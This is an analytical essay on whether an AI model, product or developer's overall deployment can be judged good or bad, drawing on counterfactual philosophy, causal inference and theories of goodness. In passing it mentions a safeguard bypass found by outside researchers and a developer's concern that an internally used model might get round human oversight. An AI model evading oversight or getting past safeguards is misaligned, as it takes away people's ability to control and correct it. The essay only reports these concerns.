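# Whether an AI System's Existence or Overall Deployment Can Be Judged Good or Bad

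## What is being judged when an AI system is called good or bad?

A verdict on an AI system as a whole is a judgment that the system, together with everything people do with it, is good or bad. Such verdicts are common in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A critic may say that a model should never have existed, and its developer may answer that the benefits outweigh the risks. Job applicants, investors and voters also ask whether the company behind a model is good or bad, and some people ask this about artificial intelligence in general. Economists, courts and developers all have ways of reaching roughly this kind of verdict, but they use quite different methods and are not always answering the same question.

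The question "Should we release this model on Monday?" is about a specific act, and the obvious alternative is to keep the model back that day and perhaps release it a month later or to fewer people. "Is this model good for the world?" specifies neither an act nor an alternative, so anyone who answers it has to decide what "this model" refers to, what sort of goodness is at stake and, for most sorts, what the model is being compared with.

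### The thing judged

The narrowest thing that could be judged is a model's trained weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to what people type. A product is the weights plus whatever the developer adds to them, such as filters, access rules and monitoring. Two products from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, show the difference unusually clearly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

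In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns earlier versions of the two products, Anthropic called Mythos 5's hacking abilities "uniquely attractive to malicious actors" and wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". Both descriptions can be true because the products have different safeguards. Two people can therefore argue over whether "the model" is dangerous without actually disagreeing, because one is thinking of weights that a thief might copy and the other of a filtered service.

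A model family is a line of successive models, such as Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A verdict on one model cannot safely be applied to the next. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest model, lists scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, of 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Someone who judged the family by the older model's usefulness or power to do harm would be relying on abilities that have since changed a lot.

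A judgment can also cover a developer's total deployment over a period, meaning all the use it makes or allows of all its models, inside and outside the company. Anthropic has committed to assessing something close to this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly deployed as of a given date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

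A company is a still larger object, because it also does research, lobbies governments and puts competitive pressure on its rivals, and AI as a technology is the largest. A verdict at one level does not automatically hold at another. A technology could be harmful on balance and still include a beneficial system, such as one that only finds security holes before attackers do. Every developer could also be fairly careful while their combined activity remained dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges a gap of this sort when it writes that overall catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and it therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

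### The decisions in a model's history

Each of these objects results from a series of choices. A developer trains a model, uses it internally, releases it to people outside the company, changes its safeguards, withdraws it and perhaps eventually deletes it. Some steps happen more than once, and some models never reach the later ones.

Training a model involves more than one decision, because a developer can stop a run halfway. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 statement, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. On that view, continuing a run is a choice that someone has to justify.

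A model can do some good or harm while only its developer's staff use it, a stage outsiders easily forget. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The protections are containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and defences against large-scale misuse once the public does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also extends the company's risk assessment to some internally deployed models, out of concern that a model might get round human oversight.

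Fable 5's first two months included a release, a withdrawal and changes of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had judged a model of this class so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

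The safeguards kept changing throughout. Some of the original ones restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing rival frontier models, and users could not see when they were applied. Anthropic estimated that these restrictions affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, it made them visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic could admit that this decision was bad without taking a position on whether the world was better with Fable 5 in it.

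The biology safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 show that a question is easier to judge when it concerns a decision. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. On 7 August it announced a retrained filter that cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original over-blocking on the grounds that the company would otherwise have held the model back until the safeguards were better, delaying general access by weeks or months. Perhaps a delay of some weeks would have been better, but both sides of that dispute are comparing the same two courses of action.

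Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights. A withdrawn model can return, as Fable 5 did after nineteen days, but a deleted one is gone unless the developer trains it again or a copy exists outside the developer's control.

A verdict on the whole history is not just the sum of verdicts on the steps, because the steps depend on each other. Training a model has a different value if the company then locks it away than if the company releases it carelessly, so nobody can judge the decision to train without some view about what comes after.

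### Four kinds of verdict

"Good" varies in meaning as much as "this model" does. Something can be good of its kind, as a knife is when it cuts well, no matter who holds it. It can also have good effects, or be good for someone in particular. Finally, it can be permissible to make, which is a judgment about whether its makers acted rightly given what they knew and whom they put at risk.

Fable 5.2 gets different marks on each. As a tool for hard technical work, it is very good of its kind. Anthropic reports that it scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test in which models carry out programming tasks as agents, compared with 42.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But the judgment depends heavily on which kind of tool is meant. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 on a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2's 51.4, and Anthropic recommends another of its models,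 Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office work.

Whether Fable 5.2 is good for someone depends on their work. It suits an engineer with a large codebase, who gets the full model, but it may well not suit a virologist. The safeguards send many biology questions to the older Opus 5, and her team must apply to a verification programme if it wants looser settings.

Whether the model's effects are good is a separate question. Anthropic warns that general availability "comes with risks", since people could misuse the model's advanced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons. The benchmark table cannot settle how serious these risks are. Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable 5.2's weights, scored 85.1 percent at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target and 76.3 percent on a test of hacking scenarios. These scores count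 in favour of the weights as an example of their kind, but in an assessment of effects they are reasons for both hope and alarm, which is why Anthropic keeps the safeguards on.

Developing an AI system can be wrong even if its effects are good, and permissible even if they are bad. A developer that skips its safety tests and gets lucky has still acted wrongly, while one that tests thoroughly and then meets an unforeseeable form of misuse may have done nothing wrong. People also disagree about what makes it permissible to create a model. Some hold that no company may impose even a small chance of catastrophe on strangers who never agreed to it, so they consider making such a model impermissible even if it goes on to cure diseases. Others think making a model is permissible whenever its expected benefits are large enough, which makes the question of permissibility nearly the same as the question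 of effects.

### Compared with what?

Judging effects usually requires comparing the actual situation with another, called the baseline. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A comparative verdict is a judgment that the world is better or worse with a thing than under a stated baseline. A non-comparative verdict relies on a standard that doesn't refer to any alternative world. The judgment on the knife seems to be non-comparative.

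Judgments of an AI system should also distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance and severity of harm from the system, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a stated baseline.

Suppose a town has several pubs, and customers of one of them, the Anchor, cause ten drink-driving crashes a year. Ten crashes a year is the Anchor's absolute risk. Suppose also that if the Anchor shut, most of its regulars would drink next door and eight of the ten crashes would still happen. Against this counterfactual baseline, in which the Anchor shuts and the other pubs stay open, the Anchor's marginal risk is two crashes a year. Against the baseline of a town with no pubs, it is at least ten, assuming nobody drives to the next town instead. Both calculations are correct, but the landlord will prefer the first baseline and the bereaved families the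 second.

Developers use the same vocabulary with some changes in meaning. Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk that remains after its protective measures, so it is a measure of the whole product. Tighter filters lower it even if the model's weights stay the same. By "marginal risk analysis" the company means arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The word "unavoidably" sets a baseline in which all other developers carry on.

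The same policy contains another baseline. In describing when a model could replace scarce experts in making novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays fixed as rivals release stronger models. Anthropic used a baseline that changes with the available models when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026. It pointed out that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. This is a fair point about what the bypass added at the time, but the demonstration might have looked less ordinary when compared with what the models of 2023 could do.

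### Three complaints about judging the whole

People who distrust judgments about whole AI systems tend to conflate three objections: that the question "Is this system good or bad?" has no definite meaning, that nobody can know the answer, and that the answer would not help anyone decide what to do. Each objection needs its own argument, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

The complaint about meaning is that the judgment lacks a baseline. A complete record of Fable 5's nineteen-day suspension, including each delayed software project and attempted break-in, would help show what a short withdrawal does. It would help far less in deciding whether the world would be better if Anthropic had never trained the model, because another developer might or might not have built something similar. "The world without Fable 5" covers both cases and many more. To establish the complaint,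 a critic has to show that the candidate baselines lead to conflicting answers and that nothing in the conversation indicates which one is meant. An unstated comparison is not enough, since people answer "Is Ann tall?" every day because they know whether Ann is a jockey or a basketball player. Where the complaint does succeed, the solution is to state a baseline, since more data cannot replace one.

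Someone who says the answer is unknowable assumes that there is one, and needs to argue that we can't get the evidence to find it. Such an argument can point out that nobody can rerun the year without the model, that its effects are spread across a great many users, and that the worst harms are rare. Rarity is the hardest of these problems to overcome. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it will get through a given year without one 99.9 percent of the time, so a quiet year hardly distinguishes it from a perfectly safe system. Still, uncertainty comes in degrees. Nobody knows exactly how many lives seat belts have saved, but hardly anyone doubts that the number is large. A critic has to show that we can't tell even whether the system's overall effect is good or bad.

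People can also disagree because their values differ. Two people can agree on a baseline and on all the forecasts, yet reach opposite verdicts because one of them gives far more weight to a small chance of a pandemic than to a large number of modest benefits. Defining the question more precisely or gathering better evidence would not resolve their disagreement.

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that an overall verdict would be useless even if we knew it. If an infallible adviser had told Anthropic in August 2026 that Fable 5 was, on balance, good for the world, the company still would not have known whether to loosen the biology filter, because the model could have been good overall with either setting. But the critics must show that no real choice depends on the verdict, and that is hard to show for every choice. A regulator considering a forced withdrawal, or an engineer wondering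 whether to join the company, does have to judge something like the whole. Even they need a slightly different verdict from the one people usually argue about. The regulator has to ask what will happen from now on if the model stays in use and if it does not, and the good or harm it has already done matters to that choice mainly as evidence.

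## What does "the world without this system" mean?

A regulator's comparison starts from today, but someone who says the world would have been better without a model compares the actual past with an imagined one, and has to decide at what point the two begin to differ. Philosophers call the "if" part of such a claim its antecedent, and the antecedent "if this model had never existed" leaves a great deal unspecified.

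"The world without this system" doesn't specify which other facts stay the same, and neither do most counterfactual antecedents. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. Nobody can list all these background facts in advance. A speaker also can't keep every other actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses an example from W. V. O. Quine to show how the conversation can partly settle which facts to keep. Had Julius Caesar been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The bomb seems right if people are discussing how ruthless Caesar was, and catapults if they are discussing the weapons he chose. People who imagine history without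 an AI model also keep some facts and drop others, and much of their disagreement is about which facts to keep.

### The smallest change to history

The most popular theory of counterfactuals among philosophers comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On Lewis's version, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. If there are closest worlds with A, this means that C holds in all of them.

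On this theory, adding a detail to the "if" clause can reverse the answer. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" may be true, even though an Olympic athlete with a broken leg would have lost. Similarly, a critic may be right that there would have been fewer cyberattacks without a certain model, while its developer is right that there would have been more if a careless rival's model had taken its place. They disagree only if they differ on whether the rival's model takes its place in the closest worlds.

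Lewis at first measured closeness by ordinary overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would surely have been a nuclear war. But the actual world has had no such war, so a world in which he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in which the war happens. Ordinary similarity therefore wrongly implies that there would have been no war.

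Choosing the comparison world by its overall similarity to ours would also make AI developers look better than they should. Suppose a company had not trained its model. A world where a rival soon launches a nearly identical one is much more like ours than a world with no such model for two years. We would then have to conclude that a rival would have filled the gap, whatever rivals were actually planning.

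In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with a ranked list of criteria for comparing worlds. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region of space and time in which the imagined world exactly matches ours, and the third is to avoid even small, local breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The imagined world therefore shares our history until shortly before the event in question, departs from it through one small "miracle", and then follows the ordinary laws. For example, a few of Nixon's neurons fire differently, he presses the button, and the missiles launch. Stopping them would take another miracle and would gain only an approximate resemblance to our world.

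Suppose a company's board voted five to four to train a model. The smallest change that would have prevented this is one director voting the other way. At the time of the vote, the staff, chips and competitors are the same as in the actual world, so people have still worked on the technology. Competitors would later notice that the model had not appeared, and some would change their plans, so you can't describe this world by just subtracting the model's effects from the actual one.

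One well-known kind of case is still a problem for Lewis's ranking. You decline to bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend tells you that you would have won. Your friend has kept the result of the toss, although it came after the imagined change and so should count for little in the ranking. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. A natural explanation is that people keep later events that the change would not have influenced. If so, the world without the model still includes a rival's launch that was already scheduled, but not one rushed out in response to the model.

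### When several changes are equally small

A different vote is only one way the company could have ended up without its model. An investor might have pulled out that week, or the chief scientist might have left for a competitor. Each of these changes is small. But after a lost vote, the team would still be in place and might win the next one, while a departing scientist might build much the same model elsewhere. Lewis's ranking doesn't clearly favour any one of these changes over the others.

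The standard example of a tie concerns two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? Stalnaker's theory assumes that there is always exactly one closest world. *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* (Shaffer 2016) explains that Stalnaker admitted this was an idealisation and dealt with ties by supervaluation, a method that considers every permissible way of picking a single closest world. A counterfactual is true if it is true on every pick, false if it is false on every pick, and otherwise indeterminate. It is therefore indeterminate whether Bizet would have been Italian. On Lewis's theory, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and also false that Verdi would have been French.

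Shaffer thinks the tie is between our reasons for each supposition and need not affect what the sentences mean. Supposing both men were Italian disturbs our other beliefs about as much as supposing both were French, so we have no reason to prefer either. Supposing both were Dutch disturbs more of our beliefs.

Now suppose the world would have been better without a model if the vote had gone the other way, but worse if the scientist had left. Lewis and Stalnaker agree that neither "the world would have been better without it" nor "the world would have been worse without it" is true, though Lewis counts both as false and Stalnaker counts both as indeterminate. They also agree that a tie affects only the claims on which the tied worlds differ. For example, it is still true that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would both have been French or both Italian, and one of them would have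 had a different nationality from his actual one.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

Alan Hájek defends a much more radical claim in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. He starts with a coin that nobody will ever toss. He thinks "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false, because nothing settles how a chance process would have turned out.

A heavy bias towards heads does not help. Suppose the coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads, and that this is enough to make it true that it would land heads. The same reasoning applies to each of a hundred million tosses, so all of them would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same reasoning the coin would not land heads every time. To avoid this contradiction, Hájek rejects the rule that a high chance of an outcome makes it true that the outcome would happen, however high the threshold is set.

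Quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny chance of going otherwise, so Hájek also counts "if I were to jump, I would come down" as false. He thinks it would be false even in a world without chance, because "if I were to jump" leaves open exactly how I jump, down to the last molecule, and in a very few of those ways I wouldn't come down.

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek sums up this second argument with the slogan "unspecificity undermines 'would'". His example is "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy." Nearly everyone he asked called it false, seemingly because they considered both cities. But Rome is easier for most of them to reach, so the closest worlds are presumably ones where they are in Rome, and the sentence is true under a theory based only on those worlds. "The world without this model" is similarly unspecific, and someone with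 a strong opinion may consider only the version that supports it.

If Hájek is right, it is almost certainly false that the world would have been better without a given model. But it is also false that a cup would have fallen if someone had let go of it, so his argument counts no more against judgments about AI than against everyday claims like this one. He does not want people to give up either kind of claim. A false counterfactual can be approximately true, and reasonable to assert, when the chance of its consequent is close to 1.

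Some philosophers defend the literal truth of ordinary counterfactuals. Karen Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that everyday conversation rightly leaves out freak possibilities. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, suggests that there are basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened. Neither reply helps much in judging AI systems. A rival taking the system's place is not a freak possibility, and an unobservable fact about whether one would have done so gives nobody a reason to believe either verdict.

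Hájek's own proposal is more useful. He replaces closeness with chance, measured at a "fork time" shortly before the event in question, when things could have gone either way. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true only if C's chance, given A, was 1 at that time. If the chance was lower, a speaker can claim only a probability, such as a 50 per cent probability that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed. Someone could similarly say of AI, "If the company had not trained the model, it is 60 per cent probable that a rival would have done so within a year."

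The imagined world should not diverge from the actual one too late. Hájek remarks that we imagine Nixon approaching the button smoothly rather than lunging for it at the last second. Similarly, if we imagine a company abandoning a model, we should also imagine what led to that decision. The company may have run out of money or seen an alarming test result, and a rival that hears about the test result might become more careful.

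### Ways for an organisation to be absent

The absence of a company can mean even more things than the absence of a model. In an online discussion in 2020, someone asked whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies such risks, began their reply by asking the same question about MIRI. They asked whether the baseline was a world in which everyone employed there vanished, or one in which the organisation collapsed and they found other jobs. Another body might also have absorbed MIRI, or it might have kept its name and staff but lost its mission.

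The respondent distinguished all these from the question of whether MIRI should have a little more or less money. Even that question has two parts that may have different answers, since firing any current employee might make things worse even if nobody left to hire would make them better.

Indirect effects made the respondent doubt overall verdicts even more. Suppose OpenAI came about partly because of DeepMind, an older AI laboratory owned by Google, and goes on to build beneficial AI where DeepMind would have failed. DeepMind would then have reduced the risk by helping to bring its rival into existence, even if everything it did directly increased it. The respondent preferred to judge narrower claims, such as whether widespread access to AI makes things worse, but was still willing to recommend, in the same answer, that people who take safety seriously consider working at OpenAI.

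The questioner replied that the baseline was a world in which OpenAI does not exist but the people who work there do, and saw that this still left the answer open. That world might be safer if OpenAI's pursuit of ever larger models was dangerous and most of its safety researchers would have found funding elsewhere. It might be more dangerous if somebody less careful would have pursued larger models anyway and OpenAI gave its safety team a structure it could not have found elsewhere.

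Naming the baseline was still useful, because it turned an unclear question into one about where people and money would have gone. That is hard to forecast, but evidence can help. Any comparison of this kind depends on similar forecasts, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's comparison of worlds with and without Anthropic.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have had a version of this argument for decades. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the motto "no causation without manipulation", which means that something can be a cause only if someone could, at least in principle, have applied or withheld it. An AI model clearly meets this condition, since its developer could have chosen not to train it.

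Many studies have estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality by observing people of different weights. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman objected that these studies did not specify which interventions on body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, they were comparing. One person may reach an index of 20 by exercising and another by having liposuction, and there is no reason to expect the two methods to affect lifespan equally.

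Their objection concerns a condition called consistency. Let Y(a) stand for the outcome a person would have under treatment a. Consistency requires that if the person actually receives a, we observe Y(a). This assumes that Y(a) is the same however a comes about. If a woman would live to 85 after reaching a body mass index of 20 through exercise, but to 80 after reaching it through surgery, then Y(20) has two values and "the effect of obesity on her lifespan" is not a single number. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) quotes Hernán and Taubman, who called this sort of counterfactual outcome "too vague a concept". "The model is absent" has the same defect if cancelling the training run would lead to a different outcome than keeping the finished model inside the company.

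*Paper 1*, a set of reading notes on the obesity article, describes two ways to get a single estimate anyway. A researcher can assume that all interventions on body mass index have the same effect, which is unlikely to be true. Or the researcher can imagine a complex intervention that gives the causes of body mass index the same distribution they have among people who are not obese, which is unlikely to be feasible. Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán later showed mathematically that a treatment with several versions can have a well-defined average effect if the versions occur in specified proportions, such as those in the population under study.

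Researchers can observe how thousands of thin people became thin, but each AI model has only one history, so nobody can count how often a model is absent because its developer never trained it.

Many epidemiologists think that the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would stop researchers from treating any state of a person as a cause, including high blood pressure and the BRCA1 gene. Researchers could then study only interventions and would have to give up methods that have served them well. They could no longer attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without first specifying how people would have become thinner.

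Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, replied to Hernán and Taubman in 2018 that causes need not be manipulable. He accused them of confusing a state with the procedures for bringing it about. In his view, researchers must allow for the procedures' side effects when estimating effects from data, but those side effects are not effects of the state itself. Pearl compared denying that obesity has its own effects to denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect.

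In Pearl's method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the researcher writes an equation for how each variable depends on others. To evaluate a counterfactual, they set one variable to the imagined value, cut its links to its usual causes, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

If a government banned a model, the ban might also frighten investors away from other companies. Pearl's method rightly excludes this from the effects of the model's absence, because the ban itself caused it. If a rival filled the gap left by the model, however, that would be an effect of the absence. With the right equations, we could calculate whether a rival would step in, so our uncertainty about rivals comes from a lack of evidence rather than an unclear question.

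But the researcher still has to choose which variable to set. "The model is absent" could mean that the company never trains the model or that it trains the model and keeps it internal, and these will affect the world differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions of this approach can handle only very simple antecedents and can't handle "either this or that", although several researchers are working on extensions.

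### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has released a model, and everyone agrees on how to measure good and harm. There are three reasonable versions of the world without it. In one, a careless rival fills the gap. In another, nobody builds a comparable model for two years. In the last, the company trains the model but keeps it internal. The model's value against each version is the value of the actual world minus the value of that version.

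| Version of absence | Model's value against it | First forecaster's weights | Second forecaster's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless rival fills the gap | +4 | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody fills it for two years | −3 | 30% | 70% |
| The company keeps the model internal | +1 | 20% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | | **+1.3** | **−1.2** |

The first forecaster multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and gets 2.0 − 0.9 + 0.2 = +1.3. The second does the same and gets 0.8 − 2.1 + 0.1 = −1.2. They agree about what the model does and how good or bad that is. But the first thinks the world is better with the model and the second thinks it is worse, mainly because they disagree about how likely a careless rival was to appear.

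### The same-sign test

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it. So if a model's value is positive compared with every version of the world without it, its average value is positive whatever the weights, and if every value is negative, so is the average. If some values are positive and others negative, the average can be either, depending on the weights.

A judgment that a system is better or worse than its absence is definite when it holds under every reasonable version of that absence. Otherwise, whoever makes the judgment has to state which version they are using or how much weight they give each one.

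The invented model fails. It would pass if two years without a comparable model were slightly worse than the actual world, changing the −3 to +0.5. The model's value would still vary eightfold from version to version. People could argue about how good it was, but they would have no grounds for calling it bad overall.

The test resembles Stalnaker's treatment of ties, but with reasonable versions of absence in place of equally close worlds. It also fits how people normally use unspecific antecedents. The paper *unspecific antecedents* gives the example "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction", which seems to imply that red wine would cause one. Likewise, someone who says the world would be better without a certain model seems committed to saying it would be better in each of the ordinary ways the model might have been missing. Health advice often passes the test. Smokers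 can stop with patches, pills or willpower, and "you would be healthier if you stopped" is clear enough because all of these are better for them than smoking.

The word "reasonable" is the weak point. If every version with any chance counted, no verdict would pass, because there is always a tiny chance that the company would have spent the money on something far worse or far better. A version should probably count only if it had a substantial chance at the fork time and nothing in the conversation has ruled it out. Both conditions leave room for cheating, since a developer can dismiss as unrealistic any world in which nobody else builds the model, and a critic can do the same with any world in which a careless rival builds it. Listing the omitted versions makes this harder.

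The test can also be too strict. A model worth +40 against one version of the world without it, +30 against another and −0.1 against the last would fail, although almost everyone would readily call it good. Reporting the full range of values alongside the result solves this.

### What the weights conceal

When a system fails the test, exact weights are sometimes unnecessary. In the example, let r be the weight on the careless rival and n the weight on nobody filling the gap for two years. The remaining weight, 1 − r − n, goes to keeping the model internal. The average value is then 4r − 3n + (1 − r − n), or 1 + 3r − 4n.

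However the rest of the weight is divided, the average is positive if n is below 25 per cent and negative if n is above four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent. Between these limits, the sign depends on how the rest is split between the other versions. Two people who disagree about the precise weights might still agree that n is below 25 per cent, and therefore that the average is positive.

Whether weights give the question a definite meaning depends on where the weights come from. The versions with the careless rival and the two-year gap both begin with the company not training the model and differ only in what happens next, so the weights on them are forecasts. Evidence about the rivals' staff, chips and plans can improve these forecasts, and it is sensible to base them on Hájek's chances at the fork time.

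Keeping the model internal is a different act by the company. If we also treat its weight as a forecast of how the company would most probably have ended up without a public model, the answer depends on when the imagined history departs from the real one. If they diverge on the eve of the launch, the model already exists, so nearly all the weight goes to keeping it internal. If they diverge a year or two earlier, much more goes to never training it. No evidence can show which date is correct for "the world without this model", because that depends on what the speaker wants to know. The first forecaster's 20 per cent and the second's 10 per cent therefore each partly reflect a choice about what the question means.

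It is better to weight only the possible outcomes of each act, and to keep the acts separate. Without the internal version, the first forecaster's other weights rescale to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The model's value is then about +1.4 compared with never training it, and +1 compared with keeping it internal. Both values are positive, so on this forecast the verdict is definite, and nobody has to decide how much weight the internal version deserves.

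For the second forecaster, the rescaled weights are about 22 and 78 per cent. The model's value is about −1.4 compared with never training it, and still +1 compared with keeping it internal. This forecaster should therefore conclude that the company ought not to have trained the model but that, once it had, releasing the model was better than keeping it internal. The forecaster could not have drawn the second conclusion from the single figure of −1.2. The alternatives to an act can also be unclear, but these two are clear enough to discuss.

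## Can something be judged good or bad without comparing it with its absence?

Both of the second forecaster's conclusions depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. A judgment that needed no such guess would be much easier to defend, and people seem to make such judgments often. They call a knife good, a famine terrible and a broken leg bad for the person who has it, usually without imagining the world without these things. Philosophers have explained these judgments in several ways, each of which suggests a way to judge an AI system without imagining its absence.

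### Good of its kind

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach divided adjectives into two logical types. "Red" is predicative, meaning that "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they can work out that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive. A big flea is not a big animal, so we learn little from "big" until we know which noun it goes with. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so two people could not discover that something is a good car by one seeing that it is good and the other seeing that it is a car.

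If Geach is right, nothing is simply good or bad, only good or bad as a particular kind of thing. Geach pointed out that this applies even to sentences like "Seggie is good", because a proper name presupposes some kind of thing. Someone who overhears the remark without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a stream, a village or a dog has not understood it. "Claude is good" is similarly incomplete, since one speaker may mean a good programming assistant and another a good influence on teenagers.

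This does not make "good" hopelessly ambiguous. Geach compared it to "the square of". Multiplying by the same number won't turn every number into its square, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, anyone who knows what a hygrometer is for can work out what a good one does, whatever their tastes.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Goodness and Advice* (1999) extended the idea beyond kinds. A thing can also be good for use in making cheesecake, good for England, good at chess or good to taste. On her view, all goodness is goodness in some way. If St Francis and chocolate shared a single property of goodness, we could sensibly ask which had more of it, but nobody understands the question of whether St Francis was better than chocolate.

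The obvious objection is that people seem to understand plain goodness and badness. A nuclear missile that flies straight and explodes on time is a good missile, and someone who calls it a terrible thing isn't judging how well it works. Geach would not accept this use of "thing", because he thought words like "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply a standard for judging something good or bad. He thought it senseless, for example, to ask whether Caesar's murder was simply a good or bad event. The murder was bad for Caesar as a living creature but served his ambition to be worshipped as a god, and we can also judge it as an act by his killers. Thomson's approach allows the missile's critic to mean that the missile is bad for the people it would kill.

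That works less well when an event is good for some people and bad for others, as nearly everything important about AI is. Thomson considers adding up the gains and losses, but rejects the total as a guide to what anyone ought to do. Suppose Ann could gain a lot by causing Bob a small loss, without affecting anyone else. The mere fact that she would gain more than he would lose does not count in favour of her doing it. But a health ministry can add up gains and losses without believing that the sum settles what is right. Similarly, someone who accepts Thomson's argument can still say that a system has been better for people on the whole, as long as they explain that this is what they mean by "good".

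Thomson also distinguishes two kinds of doubt about judging events. A "shallow" sceptic thinks we can never find out everything an act will lead to. A "deep" sceptic thinks that even if we knew all the consequences, we could not tell which were good. She thinks the deep doubt arises only because people look for plain goodness rather than goodness for someone. More evidence about an AI system's effects would therefore not resolve it, but asking whom those effects are good for might.

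### What kind of thing is a general-purpose model?

For Thomson, a good fountain pen serves the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens. It doesn't leak, its nib is smooth, and it holds enough ink for several pages. In her 2008 book *Normativity*, she called kinds such as fountain pens "goodness-fixing" because what it is to be a thing of that kind also sets the standard for a good one.

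A general-purpose AI model fits several such kinds at once, and their standards conflict. A good predictor of text continues a racist rant as accurately as it continues a recipe. A good assistant declines to continue the rant. A good tool does what its user wants, even if the user is committing fraud. This conflict, and not only the number of uses, makes the model hard to judge. People compare penknives with a dozen blades without much trouble, but a penknife's corkscrew does not make its scissors worse. Refusing questions about pathogens makes a model a worse research tool and a safer public service, and the idea of a general-purpose model does not determine how to trade usefulness for research against safety.

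A developer can remove the conflict by writing down what its model is for and how it should behave, and testing the model against that document. This gives a fairly clear verdict without requiring anyone to imagine a world without the model. The verdict matters to other people only if the document describes something worth having.

Geach held that something can be good of its kind without being good for the world. He could call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him. Something good of a narrow kind also need not be good of a wider kind that includes it. A tennis stroke is a human act, but being a good tennis stroke does not make it a good human act. For the same reason, being a good coding model does not make a system a good technology or a good thing to have built.

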